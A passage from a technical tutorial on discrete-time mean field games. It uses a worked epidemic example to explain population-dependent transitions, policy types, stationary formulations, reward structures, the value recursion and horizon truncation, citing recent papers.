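This matters for algorithms that look for an equilibrium by averaging the flows of successive policies. Laurière and colleagues (2022) interpret such an average as the flow of a population divided among the earlier policies. This interpretation is exact only if the transitions don't depend on the population. Guo and Laurière point out that a policy recovered from an averaged flow need not reproduce that flow. In the example above, everyone goes out at time 1 in both trajectories, and so also in their average. But if 51.72% are infected at time 1 and everyone goes out, the infected share at time 2 must be 56.43%. The averaged share is different, so no policy generates the averaged flow of states and actions. In the concert room, by contrast, the right weighted average of two policies always generates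 the average of their flows.

A kernel that does not depend on ν_t also makes equilibria easier to find, because the forward equation becomes a set of linear constraints on the joint distributions ν_0, ..., ν_T. If the rewards are also linear in ν_t, Guo and Laurière show that equilibria can in principle be found by solving a finite list of linear programs. When the kernel depends on ν_t, the constraints contain products of unknowns and the optimization problem is in general no longer convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local optimum that is not an equilibrium. Guo and Laurière's uniqueness theorem and their guarantee for finite populations also assume a kernel that does not depend on the population, so neither covers the epidemic game.

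When transitions depend on the population, a small error in the starting distribution can also grow, whereas an ordinary Markov chain never moves two distributions further apart. Early in an epidemic, while everyone goes out, the infected share grows by about half at each step, and an error in it grows at the same rate. Initial shares of 1% and 2% become 7.3% and 13.7% after five steps, so a difference of one percentage point grows to more than six. An agent planning against the wrong flow would then misjudge its risk as well as its reward. Much later the difference vanishes, as both populations approach 63%.

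### Continuous states

Positions, speeds and bank balances can take any value in a range, and it is then usually more convenient to describe the movement of an agent by a function than by a table of probabilities:

x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t, a_t, μ_t, ε_t).

Here x_t is the agent's state and ε_t is random noise that each agent draws independently at each time. The function and the kernel describe the same transitions. In the epidemic game, ε_t can be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A susceptible agent who goes out becomes infected if ε_t is below 0.81 μ_t(infected), and an infected agent recovers if ε_t is below 0.3.

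Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, single out the case

x_{t+1} = x_t + b_t(x_t, a_t, μ_t) + σ ε_t,

in which the drift b is the expected movement and the volatility σ sets the size of the noise, usually drawn from a normal distribution. It is what one gets by cutting a continuous-time model into steps. If each step lasts a time h, the drift per step is proportional to h and the noise to √h. The square root appears because the variances of independent shocks add up. With 100 steps per unit of time, each shock has a hundredth of the total variance and so a tenth of the total standard deviation.

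As h shrinks to zero, the equation becomes the stochastic differential equation

dX_t = b_t(X_t, a_t, μ_t) dt + σ dW_t,

where W is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Most of the literature on mean field games works with equations of this type. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) starts from the version with N players, each of whom has an independent Brownian motion and a drift that depends on the empirical distribution. When μ_t is the distribution of X_t itself, mathematicians speak of a McKean–Vlasov equation, the continuous counterpart of the nonlinear chain above.

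For a simple case, let the animals in a herd move halfway towards the herd's average position m_t at each step:

x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5 (m_t − x_t) + ε_t.

A herd at kilometre 0 stays near 0, and a herd at kilometre 10 stays near 10. If the two herds are the same size and merge, their average position is 5, and the animals move to around 2.5 and 7.5. The map is nonlinear for the same reason as in the two-towns example. Saldi and colleagues study a more general model with this structure, in which an agent's next state is the average of its pairwise interactions with all the agents, plus noise.

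When states and actions are continuous, the forward equation keeps its form, with an integral over states and actions in place of the sums. In continuous time it becomes a partial differential equation, the Fokker–Planck equation, which is solved forward from the initial distribution, while the continuous-time Bellman equation is solved backward from the horizon.

### Density at a point

An animal in the herd needs to know only the average position of the others. Other transition rules depend on how crowded it is exactly where the agent stands. On a continuous space, these rules use the density at that point, because the share of agents at any exact point is zero when the population is spread out smoothly. For people on a beach, the density is the share per metre of beach.

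This problem remains on a grid, though it is harder to see. Suppose an agent's infection risk is 0.81 times the share of the population in its own cell. If the modeller divides every cell into four, each new cell holds about a quarter as many people, so the risk falls to about a quarter of its value, although nothing about the disease has changed. A rule that uses the density gives about the same risk on both grids.

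Transitions that depend on density raise a separate difficulty, because density can change abruptly when people hardly move. Suppose people stand evenly along a beach, and everyone in each even-numbered metre steps one metre over into the neighbouring odd-numbered one. The density doubles in half of the places and drops to zero in the others. The same happens with strips a centimetre wide. By the usual measures of distance between distributions, the two crowds are then almost identical, yet an agent at a given spot faces very different conditions. Saldi and colleagues assume that the kernel changes little between such nearly identical distributions, which excludes most rules based on the density at a point.

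A simulation that tracks a finite sample of agents produces a list of positions, which has no density. The usual remedy is to replace each agent with a small bell curve and add up the curves. Magnino and colleagues object that this can change the game. For example, with bell curves five metres wide, an empty lane between two packed rows of towels would count as crowded.

They instead train a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that takes random draws from a simple distribution, such as the normal distribution, and moves them to agents' positions through an invertible function. Wherever the function stretches space by a factor of two, it halves the density, so the network can compute the density at any point and time as well as sample agents. In their experiments, it also sampled the population ten times faster than the methods they compared it with.

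## Policies indexed by time

The forward equation needs a rule π_t(a | s) for every time step, so a policy is a sequence of such rules. In the epidemic game, only susceptible agents have a real choice, so a policy can be written as one number per time step, the probability q_t that a susceptible agent goes out. With T = 2, the policy of distancing at time 0 and then going out is q = (0, 1, 1).

An agent needs to know only the time and its own state to follow a time-indexed policy. Guo and Laurière call such policies decentralised, a term Huang, Malhamé and Caines used earlier. In a game with N players, a player's policy could also depend on the states of all the others. Laurière and colleagues point out that excluding this dependence generally changes the game's Nash equilibria.

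The policy depends on time because the game ends at a deadline and because the distribution of agents over states changes. Most models have both features, but we can remove either one to study the effect of the other.

### The deadline

A deadline can change what an agent does over time even when it acts alone. In the one-agent version of the epidemic game, the infected share stayed at 0.6, yet the susceptible agent distanced at time 0 and went out afterwards. It did so because a later infection has less time to cause harm before the deadline.

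Now remove the deadline. Keep the share at 0.6 forever and let the agent discount an infinite future with γ = 0.9. A susceptible agent at time 7 faces exactly the same future as one at time 0, so it has no reason to act differently. Suppose that it always distances, and let D be the amount by which a susceptible agent is better off than an infected one. The infected agent pays 1 now and the susceptible one pays 0.5. At the next step, the susceptible agent is healthy for certain and the infected one with probability 0.3, so

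D = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 × D, which gives D = 1.351.

Going out would bring an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.486 × 1.351 = 0.59, which exceeds the loss of 0.5 from distancing, so the agent distances at every step. Guo and Laurière state more generally that, under suitable conditions, a discounted MDP with an infinite horizon has an optimal policy that does not depend on time if its transition probabilities and reward do not change over time.

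Making time part of the state also removes the time index from a finite-horizon problem, so that "susceptible at time 0" and "susceptible at time 1" become different states. This only changes the notation, but neural networks usually learn such policies this way. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) gives the network the time step as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the current position, because the network might treat values between two steps as meaningful if time were entered as an ordinary number.

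### The moving population

To see the effect of the population alone, we keep the infinite horizon and γ = 0.9 but prescribe a flow that changes. The infected share is 0.9 at time 0 and 0.1 from time 1 on. We chose this flow to make the calculation easy. It is not an equilibrium, because the rules of the game cannot produce it. Only 30% of infected agents recover in one step, so the share at time 1 would be at least 0.63.

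From time 1 onwards the risk of going out is 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081. Suppose that the agent goes out whenever it is susceptible. At the next step, a susceptible agent is then healthy with probability 0.919 and an infected one with probability 0.3. The advantage of being healthy is

D = 1 + 0.9 × (0.919 − 0.3) × D, which gives D = 2.258.

The expected loss from going out is the discount factor times the risk times D:

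| Time | Infected share | Risk | Expected loss from going out | Cost of distancing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.48 | 0.5 | keep distance |
| 1, 2, 3, ... | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.16 | 0.5 | go out |

The agent distances at time 0 and, as we supposed, goes out from time 1 onwards. Since there is no deadline and the rules are fixed, only the change in the infected share can explain the switch. Laurière and colleagues make the same point about rewards, noting that r(s, a, μ_t) changes with μ_t even if r does not depend on time.

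Ignoring time would lower the return. An agent that is susceptible at time 0 has an expected return of −1.98 if it distances once and then goes out, compared with −2.96 if it always goes out and −5 if it always distances.

### Why the policy need not read the distribution

The same agent could follow a rule that doesn't depend on time. If the infected share will be 0.1 from the next step on, distancing is worthwhile whenever the current share exceeds about 0.30. Under the rule "distance if more than 30% are infected", the agent distances at time 0 and goes out afterwards, as it does under the time-indexed policy. A policy can use time in place of the distribution because the infected share at each time is known.

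This holds for any flow that is known in advance. Take a policy π_t(a | s, μ) that reads the population distribution, and insert the distribution that the flow has at time t:

π'_t(a | s) = π_t(a | s, μ_t).

The new policy reads only the time and the agent's own state, but it chooses the same actions with the same probabilities. A single agent cannot push the population off its path, so it never meets a distribution for which the two policies differ. Reading the distribution therefore cannot raise its return. (With ten players it might, because one player's infection changes the share, and others who read the share would react.)

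If no shock hits everyone at once, an agent who knows the starting distribution and everyone's policy can compute the flow with the forward equation. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, give this as the reason the standard theory can be limited to strategies that depend on an agent's own state.

Conversely, a policy that takes the distribution as input may not need the time step. If P and r are fixed, the horizon is infinite and everyone follows the same time-independent rule for reacting to the distribution, then the current distribution determines the whole future flow, and the date adds no information. Liang and colleagues use strategies of this kind in an infinite-horizon setting. With a finite horizon, the remaining time matters too, and Wu and colleagues give the network the time step as well as the agent's state and the distribution.

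### When the flow is not known in advance

Common noise, such as a change in the weather, makes the flow random. The transition kernel P_t(s' | s, a, μ_t, ε⁰) includes it as an extra argument ε⁰, drawn once per step for the whole population.

Agents also may not know the starting distribution, or the population may leave its predicted path because some agents make mistakes. Laurière and colleagues note that policies that don't take the distribution as an input are optimal only against the equilibrium flow and cannot adjust when the population leaves it. If the share at time 1 were 0.9 instead of 0.1, an agent following the time-indexed policy above would still go out, at a risk of 0.729.

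Liang and colleagues study a further case in which agents know only a set of possible transition probabilities. Each agent plans for the worst case in that set. Even if everyone's policy is known, the flow of the population distribution depends on which probabilities apply, so the agents observe the distribution.

The prescribed flow shows what this information is worth. Suppose that a susceptible agent considers shares of 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely at time 0, and knows that the share will be 0.1 afterwards. Without seeing the share, it compares an average loss of 0.82 from going out with the 0.5 for distancing, and distances. If it can see the share, it distances in the bad case and goes out in the good one, for an average loss of

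0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.33.

Reading the distribution reduces the loss by a third.

### Policies that read the distribution

A population-dependent policy has the form π_t(a | s, μ_t). It is called a master policy if it is an equilibrium policy from every starting distribution. The name comes from the master equation, which Lions used to describe how an agent's value depends on the distribution.

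Population-dependent policies are much harder to compute than time-indexed ones. For the epidemic game with T = 50, a time-indexed policy consists of 51 numbers, one q_t for each time. A population-dependent policy requires a function of the infected share at each time. If agents move on a grid of 11 by 11 cells, a population-dependent policy has 120 inputs for the distribution alone, so researchers approximate it with neural networks.

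Wu and colleagues tested how much the extra input helps. They trained the same algorithm with and without the distribution as an input, on several starting distributions at once. They measured exploitability, the most that one agent can gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the policy, which is zero at an equilibrium. These are the results after 200 training iterations:

| Game | Without the distribution | With the distribution |
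|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over a grid, first version | 163.4 | 78.2 |
| Spreading out over a grid, second version | 159.7 | 60.0 |
| Getting close to a beach bar but avoiding the crowd | 61.7 | 22.1 |
| Staying near the population's average position | 0 | 8.2 |

Policies that take the distribution as input do much better in the first three games, though they remain well short of equilibrium. In the last game, the equilibrium policy hardly depends on the distribution under the conditions tested, and adding it as an input made the result worse, presumably because the network had more to learn. When Wu and colleagues trained on a single starting distribution in the grid games, all the methods did well, as expected if the time step can replace the distribution as an input.

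*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* compares policies that depend on the population distribution with policies that don't, under common noise. In its experiments, two learners imitate an expert, which is an approximate equilibrium policy that takes the distribution as input. Only one of the learners has access to the distribution. That learner came closer to the expert in all three games, while the other learned roughly the expert's average action. The comparison favours the first learner by design, since the expert's actions depend on the distribution. Even so, its advantage in reward was less clear in a game about choosing between two night clubs, so a policy can differ visibly from the equilibrium policy without greatly reducing a single agent's reward.

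With common noise, one must also decide how much of the past a policy should depend on. If it depends on every past shock and each step has two possible shocks, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible histories after 50 steps. When shocks are independent from one step to the next, the current population distribution can replace this history, because past shocks affect the future only through that distribution. *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) uses this setting.

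Some shocks last, however. If a beach bar closes and stays closed, the distribution of agents just after the closure is the same as if the bar had stayed open, so agents also need to know whether the bar is open. This information can be part of a state that all agents share. Wu and colleagues instead give the network every shock so far, with zeros for future steps.

Lambrecht and Laurière add the game's parameters as another input to the policy. They want to infer unknown parameters, such as how strongly agents dislike crowds, from observed population flows. To do this, they solve one larger game whose equilibrium policy covers all the candidate values, so they don't have to solve a new game to test each one. They apply the method to simulated games and to public data from an electricity market.

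### The stationary formulation

A time-indexed policy for an infinite horizon is an infinite list of rules. Much of the literature avoids this by looking for a stationary equilibrium, which consists of a policy π(a | s) and a distribution μ that both stay constant. In such an equilibrium, the forward equation maps μ to itself when everyone uses π, and no other policy gives a higher discounted return to an agent who faces μ forever.

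In the stationary formulation, individual agents keep changing state while the distribution stays constant. For example, when 63% of the population is infected and everyone goes out, 18.9% of the population recovers at each step and another 18.9% falls ill. Laurière and colleagues mention economies in a steady state and flocks of birds, where the flock can keep its shape while every bird moves. They consider the stationary formulation unsuitable for a crowd walking to a destination, because the aim there is to predict the movement.

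Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, distinguish the stationary formulation from a similar one in which a newcomer joins a population that has already settled down. The newcomer can start in any state, whereas in the stationary formulation its starting state is drawn from μ. They prove that the two have the same solutions if, under every policy considered, an agent can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. They also expect the time-indexed equilibrium policy to approach the stationary one as time passes, and verify this for a continuous model they can solve exactly.

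In the epidemic game, a healthy agent cannot fall ill if nobody else is infected, so the condition fails. At γ = 0.5 the game has two stationary equilibria, and everyone goes out in both.

- If nobody is infected, going out carries no risk, distancing costs 0.5, and the share stays at 0.
- If the share is 17/27, or about 0.63, the risk is 0.51. Being healthy is worth D = 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.19) = 1.105, so going out brings an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.51 × 1.105 = 0.28. This is less than 0.5, so agents go out and the share stays where it is.

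In the time-dependent game, the starting distribution determines which of the two outcomes occurs. At γ = 0.5, going out is the best response to every flow that the rules can produce, so each starting distribution has one equilibrium flow. A population with no infections stays healthy. If 1% are infected at time 0, the infected share passes 60% after fifteen steps and settles at 63%. The stationary formulation has no starting distribution, so it admits both outcomes and does not determine which will occur.

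The result also depends on how much agents care about the future. At γ = 0.9, the expected loss from going out when 63% of agents are infected is 0.55, so agents would start to distance and the 63% state is no longer an equilibrium. The disease-free equilibrium remains, and there is now a stationary equilibrium with about 51% infected, in which three quarters of the healthy agents go out at each step.

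### The discounted distribution

Another formulation also uses a constant policy but keeps some memory of the start. It replaces the flow with a weighted average,

μ_γ = (1 − γ) × (μ_0 + γ μ_1 + γ² μ_2 + ...),

and agents face μ_γ at every step. The flow inside the average is itself computed with μ_γ in the transition kernel, so μ_γ has to be consistent with itself. Laurière and colleagues give an interpretation: if an agent stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, μ_γ is the distribution of the state in which it stops. They use this formulation for games in which agents explore an area, because a single distribution then summarises how well the population has covered it.

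For the epidemic game with γ = 0.5 and everyone going out, half of the weight falls on time 0. The other half falls on the later steps, whose average is what one more step of the epidemic makes of the average itself. If i_0 is the infected share at the start and m is the infected share in the average, then

m = 0.5 i_0 + 0.5 × [0.7 m + 0.81 m (1 − m)].

This equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1 for each starting share, and going out is the best response to it:

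| Infected share at the start | Time-dependent game | Stationary equilibrium | Discounted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays at 0 | 0 or 63% | 0 |
| 1% | rises towards 63% | 0 or 63% | 2% |
| 60% | rises towards 63% | 0 or 63% | 61% |

The starting distribution matters again, but the average doesn't show how the epidemic develops. In the middle row, agents behave as if 2% of the population would always be infected, while the infected share passes 60% in the time-dependent game. This difference hardly affects the return of an agent with γ = 0.5, who gives almost no weight to what happens after fifteen steps. But a health authority that used the 2% as a forecast would badly underestimate the epidemic.

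## Running rewards and the discounted finite-horizon return

The forward equation describes where agents go under a given policy, but not whether they would want to follow it. To represent their preferences, the model gives each agent a reward at every time step and sums the discounted rewards over the finite horizon.

### The running reward

The running reward r(s, a, μ_t) is the number an agent receives at time t if it is in state s and takes action a while the population distribution is μ_t. If the reward function changes over time, as when a toll applies only at rush hour, it is written r_t. In games where agents affect one another through their actions, the joint distribution ν_t of states and actions replaces μ_t.

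A reward need not depend on all of its inputs. In the epidemic game, for example, it does not depend on the infected share, so other people's infections lower an agent's return only by making the agent more likely to fall ill.

Many models also include a terminal reward r_T(s), which depends on the agent's final state. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, study agents who interact through a network of weighted contacts. The agents act and collect running rewards at times 0 to T − 1, then receive a terminal reward at time T without acting. The paper applies the model to traders who liquidate a portfolio of shares. In such problems, a terminal reward can penalise a trader for any shares still unsold at the deadline.

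The reward at time 2, the last step of the epidemic game, already works like a terminal reward. Agents gain nothing by distancing then, so the reward is −1 for an infected agent and 0 for a healthy one.

A terminal reward can also represent rewards beyond the horizon. Without one, susceptible agents go out at time 2 because an illness that starts at time 3 does not lower their return. Suppose we add a terminal reward of −1.667 for being infected at time 3, the level at which the loss from an infection settled in the one-agent version with a long horizon. If 49.13% of the population is infected at time 2, the risk of infection from going out is 0.398 and the expected loss is 0.398 × 1.667 = 0.663. Distancing lowers the reward by only 0.5, so susceptible agents now distance at time 2.

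### What rewards are made of

Most rewards in the literature combine a few standard terms. The beach bar game of Magnino and colleagues has three of them:

r(x, a, μ) = −C₁ |x − x_bar|² − C₂ μ(x) − C₃ |a|².

An agent's position x lies between 0 and 1, the bar is at 0.5, and the action a is a step of up to 0.3 in either direction. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ set the relative importance of being near the bar, avoiding the crowd and saving effort.

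The last term is the penalty for acting. Because it squares the step length, one step of 0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.04 × C₃, while two steps of 0.1 incur half as much in total. Agents therefore do better to start early and move in small steps. In the crowd-motion model of Guo and Laurière, the penalty is proportional to the step length, so splitting a movement into smaller steps does not reduce the total.

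The first term is a preference for a place, and here any progress towards the bar raises the reward. Guo and Laurière instead give a bonus for each time step that an agent spends in a target cell, and nothing elsewhere. An agent five cells away gets no immediate benefit from its next step, but it moves because the bonus raises the value of states closer to the target. This effect appears only in the value function.

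The middle term is crowd aversion. The density μ(x) enters it linearly, so a doubling of the density from 0.1 to 0.2 costs a tenth as much as a doubling from 1 to 2. Other models use the logarithm, under which each doubling costs the same. The survey by Laurière and colleagues does this in its beach towel game, with the reward

r(a, ξ) = −|a − a_stall| − ln ξ(a),

where ξ(a) is the density of towels at position a. A spot right beside the ice cream stall with 1.65 times the average density is then as good as a spot of average density half a beach away, because ln 1.65 is about 0.5.

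A drawback of the logarithm is that the reward grows without limit as a place empties. In a game where people spread out through four connected rooms, Magnino and colleagues add a tiny constant to the density before taking the logarithm. They describe this reward as entropy maximisation because the population average of −log μ(x) is the entropy of the distribution, which is largest when the crowd is spread evenly.

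Crowding can also increase the penalty for moving, an effect Guo and Laurière call congestion. An agent who stands still in a packed cell incurs no congestion penalty, but crowd aversion would still lower its reward.

Some agents prefer company. Another game of Magnino and colleagues has the reward

r(x, a, μ) = −5 (x − 0.6)² − 0.1 a² − (x − m)²,

where m is the population's average position. Apart from the cost of moving, the best position is 0.5 if the population's average is 0, and 0.6 if the population has gathered at 0.6. This term attracts agents to the average and not to other people as such. If half of the population stands at −1 and the other half at 1, the term is largest at 0, where there is nobody.

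### The return against a flow

The return adds up the running rewards for an agent who uses policy π while the population follows the flow μ:

J(π; μ) = E[ r(s_0, a_0, μ_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1, μ_1) + ... + γ^T r(s_T, a_T, μ_T) ].

The agent's starting state is drawn from μ_0, its actions from π, and its next states from the transition kernel P_t(s' | s, a, μ_t). The expectation averages only over these draws, since the flow itself is not random. In the epidemic game with γ = 1, suppose every susceptible agent distances at time 0 and goes out afterwards. About 26% of agents stay healthy throughout and receive a total reward of −0.5, while about 29% are ill at all three times and receive −3. The return is the average total over all agents, including the rest, whose totals are in between.

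The policy and the flow are separate arguments of J. The flow fixes the reward r(s, a, μ_t) for every time, state and action. An agent that changes its policy changes how often it receives each of these rewards, but not the rewards themselves. In the beach example, one person moving a towel next to the stall doesn't change the density there. If everyone moves there, the density rises and the spot becomes less appealing.

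The return when everyone uses π is J(π; μ^π), where μ^π is the flow that π produces, so changing the policy also changes the flow. Angiuli and colleagues show that maximising this quantity solves mean field control, a different problem in which the agents cooperate. Finding a best response requires holding the flow fixed while varying the policy, so a program that recomputes the flow for every candidate policy solves the cooperative problem instead.

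### The value recursion

Once the flow is fixed, the agent faces an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities change over time. Backward induction solves it as before, with the flow's distribution for each time inserted:

V_T(s) = max over a of r(s, a, μ_T),

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a, μ_t) + γ × Σ_s' P_t(s' | s, a, μ_t) V_{t+1}(s') ].

If the game ends with a terminal reward and no action, V_T(s) is r_T(s). The quantity in square brackets is usually called the Q-function and written Q_t(s, a). Replacing the maximum with the average over a given policy's actions evaluates that policy instead of finding the best one. In either case, averaging V_0 over the starting distribution gives the return.

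Take the epidemic flow in which susceptible agents distance at time 0 and go out at time 1, so that the infected shares are 0.6, 0.42 and 0.4913. With γ = 1, the action values are:

| Time | State | Go out | Keep distance | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | susceptible | 0 | −0.5 | go out |
| 2 | infected | −1 | −1.5 | go out |
| 1 | susceptible | −0.3402 | −0.5 | go out |
| 1 | infected | −1.7 | −2.2 | go out |
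| 0 | susceptible | −1.0011 | −0.8402 | keep distance |
| 0 | infected | −2.2921 | −2.7921 | go out |

The infected share at time 2 does not affect these values, because no reward depends on it and the game ends before anyone can fall ill again. The share at time 1 sets the risk of going out at that time to 0.3402, compared with 0.486 when the share stayed at 0.6. A susceptible agent at time 1 is therefore better off than with a constant share, so there is more to gain from still being healthy by then. Distancing at time 0 is now better than going out by 0.161, compared with 0.090 under the constant share.

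The agent starts out susceptible with probability 0.4 and infected with probability 0.6, so its return under the best policy is

0.4 × (−0.8402) + 0.6 × (−2.2921) = −1.7113.

### The return as a sum over shares

The second way to compute a return goes forward in time. Let m_t(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at time t, which is the agent's own law from the section on transitions. Then

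J(π; μ) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_s Σ_a m_t(s) π_t(a | s) r(s, a, μ_t).

Guo and Laurière call the products m_t(s) π_t(a | s) the occupation measure. In the epidemic game with T = 2, it consists of twelve numbers, one for each combination of time, state and action. For a fixed flow, the return and the constraints are both linear in the occupation measure, so finding a best response is a linear program.

An agent who follows the same policy as everyone else has the same law as the population, so m_t equals μ_t and the population's shares suffice. At time 0, the infected share costs 0.6, and distancing by the other 40% costs 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The infected shares cost 0.42 at time 1 and 0.4913 at time 2. The total is

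−0.8 − 0.42 − 0.4913 = −1.7113,

which agrees with backward induction.

For an agent who always goes out while the others distance at time 0, the weights are its own probabilities of being infected, 0.6, 0.6144 and 0.5613. Its return is −1.7757. On average, this agent is ill for 1.776 of the three time steps, compared with 1.511 for one who distances. Distancing therefore avoids an average of 0.264 steps of illness and incurs an average penalty of 0.2.

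Magnino and colleagues write the return as such a sum, but take the weights from the flow that would result if the whole population used π. These weights are correct if the transitions do not depend on the population, as in their beach bar and four-room games, or if everyone uses π. Otherwise they can give the wrong return. For the lone agent who always goes out, they would give −0.6 − 0.6144 − 0.6220 = −1.8364, which is the return when everybody goes out.

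The sum also shows where a policy loses return. The difference V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) is what an agent loses by taking action a in state s at time t and acting optimally from then on. Guo and Laurière prove that the gap between the best return and that of any other policy is the sum of these losses, weighted by the policy's occupation measure. The agent who always goes out acts suboptimally only when it is susceptible at time 0, which happens with probability 0.4. It then loses 0.161, so the weighted loss is 0.064, the gap between the best return, −1.7113, and this agent's return, −1.7757.

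### Conventions that change the formula

Authors write the finite-horizon return in several ways. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Mean-Field Terminal Value Problem*, for instance, minimise a discounted sum of costs, with the discount factor written β. The table compares their formula with others:

| | Times of running rewards | Discount factor | Terminal reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
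| Guo and Laurière | 0 to T | part of r_t | can be the last reward | maximise reward |
| Laurière and colleagues (2022) | 0 to T | none | none | maximise reward |
| Cui and Koeppl | 0 to T − 1 | none | none | maximise reward |
| Amini and colleagues | 0 to T − 1 | none | at time T | maximise reward |
| Aydın and colleagues | 0 to T | β | none | minimise cost |

Adding or removing one reward can change the best policy. Under Cui and Koeppl's convention, T = 2 means two rewards, so the epidemic game ends at time 1. At time 0, a susceptible agent then expects to lose 0.486 by going out and 0.5 by distancing, so it goes out. In our three-step game, which has three rewards (T = 3 in their convention), it should distance. The survey by Laurière and colleagues sums an individual's rewards up to time T, but its formula for the population's average return, which should be the same sum, stops at T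 − 1.

**Costs and rewards.** A cost is a reward with the opposite sign. Angiuli and colleagues also minimise costs, as much of the mean field literature does, and point out that this loses nothing. In their notation, the epidemic returns would be costs of 1.7113 and 1.7757, and the smaller is better. Maxima in the value recursion become minima, and the inequality that defines an equilibrium reverses.

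Adding the same constant to every reward also doesn't change the best policy, as long as the game always has the same length. If each healthy step earned 1 and each infected step earned 0, every return in the three-step game would rise by 3. Distancing at time 0 would then give 1.2887 and always going out would give 1.2243.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for the action at time t often has the index t + 1, because the agent receives it together with its next state. The reward's amount and discounting stay the same. Angiuli and colleagues use this index when they introduce single-agent learning.

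Many finite-horizon papers omit the discount factor γ because their rewards can depend on time. Setting r_t(s, a, μ) = γ^t r(s, a, μ) makes the undiscounted sum equal the discounted one, so a theorem for time-dependent rewards covers both the discounted and undiscounted cases.

Where the discount factor goes affects the units of the value function. V_t discounts rewards to time 0 if γ^t is part of the reward, and to time t if γ appears in the recursion. With γ = 0.7, an infected agent at time 1 has a value of −1.49 with γ in the recursion and 0.7 × (−1.49) = −1.043 with γ^t in the reward. A program that puts γ^t into the rewards and γ into the recursion discounts twice.

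### What discounting does when the sum is finite

In an infinite-horizon game, discounting keeps the total reward finite. A sum of T + 1 bounded rewards is finite anyway, and according to Aydın and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers often set the discount factor to 1 in that case. A factor below 1 can still change the best policy.

In the epidemic game, distancing costs 0.5 at time 0, while its benefits come later. Against the flow 0.6, 0.42, 0.4913, distancing at time 0 lowers a susceptible agent's probability of being infected by 0.486 at time 1 and by 0.175 at time 2. With γ = 1 this is worth 0.661, which exceeds the cost. With γ = 0.7 it is worth

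0.7 × 0.486 + 0.49 × 0.175 = 0.426,

so the agent should go out at once. It also goes out at time 1, where distancing would save only 0.7 × 0.3402 = 0.238. The return of always going out is now −1.3051, compared with −1.3347 for distancing at time 0. The best response switches at a discount factor just below 0.8. (The flow is the same in all these comparisons, although it would change if everybody went out.)

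As with the discounted distribution, we can read γ as the probability that the game continues after each step. The discounted return is then the expected undiscounted total reward up to the random end. If the game may end before time 2, an agent has less reason to protect its health at time 0.

The effect of a given γ depends on the horizon and the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 hardly affects a game with three steps, but it reduces the weight of a reward at time 50 to 0.61. If γ is 0.9 per day and a modeller switches to half-day steps, the factor per step should be the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, and each running reward should be half as large. Keeping γ at 0.9 would make the agents more impatient because the time grid is finer.

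### Using a finite horizon for an infinite one

Instead of looking for a stationary equilibrium, researchers can also deal with an infinite horizon by cutting the game off at some time T. Discounting limits the error. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, the rewards after time T add up to at most

γ^{T+1} r_max + γ^{T+2} r_max + ... = γ^{T+1} r_max / (1 − γ).

In the epidemic game, the largest loss in one step is 1.5, for an infected agent who distances. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, the rewards that the cut-off removes are worth at most

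0.9^51 × 1.5 / 0.1 = 0.070.

For comparison, an agent who stayed ill forever would lose 10. Bringing the bound below 0.01 takes 70 rewards, so T = 69. With γ = 0.99 it takes 957, because later rewards are discounted less.

For any policy, the returns in the shortened and infinite games differ by at most the bound. The best policy for the shortened game therefore falls short of the best infinite-horizon policy by at most twice the bound, whatever it does after time T. In the epidemic game, the shortfall is at most the bound itself, because all rewards are zero or negative and so stopping at T never lowers a policy's return.

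The argument requires bounded rewards. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) assumes that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. A reward of −ln μ(x) violates this bound when places can be empty.

The bound also takes the flow as given. In a game, cutting off the future changes everybody's policy and hence the flow, so a small tail does not by itself show that the equilibrium of the shortened game is close to that of the infinite one. *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025) proves that if the equilibria of longer and longer discounted games approach a limit, this limit is an equilibrium of the infinite game. Under stronger assumptions, which limit how sharply rewards and transitions can respond to changes in the population, it also proves that the error shrinks exponentially with the horizon. *A Probabilistic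 Approach to Discounted Infinite Horizon and Invariant Mean Field Games* (2024) shows that the infinite-horizon solution approximately solves the finite game, with an error that falls exponentially as the horizon grows.

With γ = 1 and no horizon, the sum generally diverges, and some authors maximise the long-run average reward per step instead.

An ordinary finite game treats everything after time T as worth zero, which is why agents stop distancing near the end. Aydın and colleagues improve the approximation by instead prescribing a terminal Q-function, which gives a value to each state and action after the last step. They look for one that the last step of the recursion reproduces, so that adding another step would not change the values there. They also add a small penalty that makes every best response unique. Under their conditions, which include a sufficiently small discount factor,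 the final part of the finite game approaches a stationary equilibrium as the horizon grows, even if the game has several such equilibria. The terminal Q-function is only a computational device, and the resulting recursion need not maximise any single sum of rewards.

The terminal reward of −1.667 in the epidemic game does the same job for a single agent. If the infected share stays at 0.6 and γ = 1, a susceptible agent distances whenever an infection at the next step would cost it 1.667. One step earlier, the damage from being infected is then

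0.5 + 0.7 × 1.667 = 1.667,

so the agent distances at every step, including the last.

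## Equilibrium: a best response that reproduces its own population

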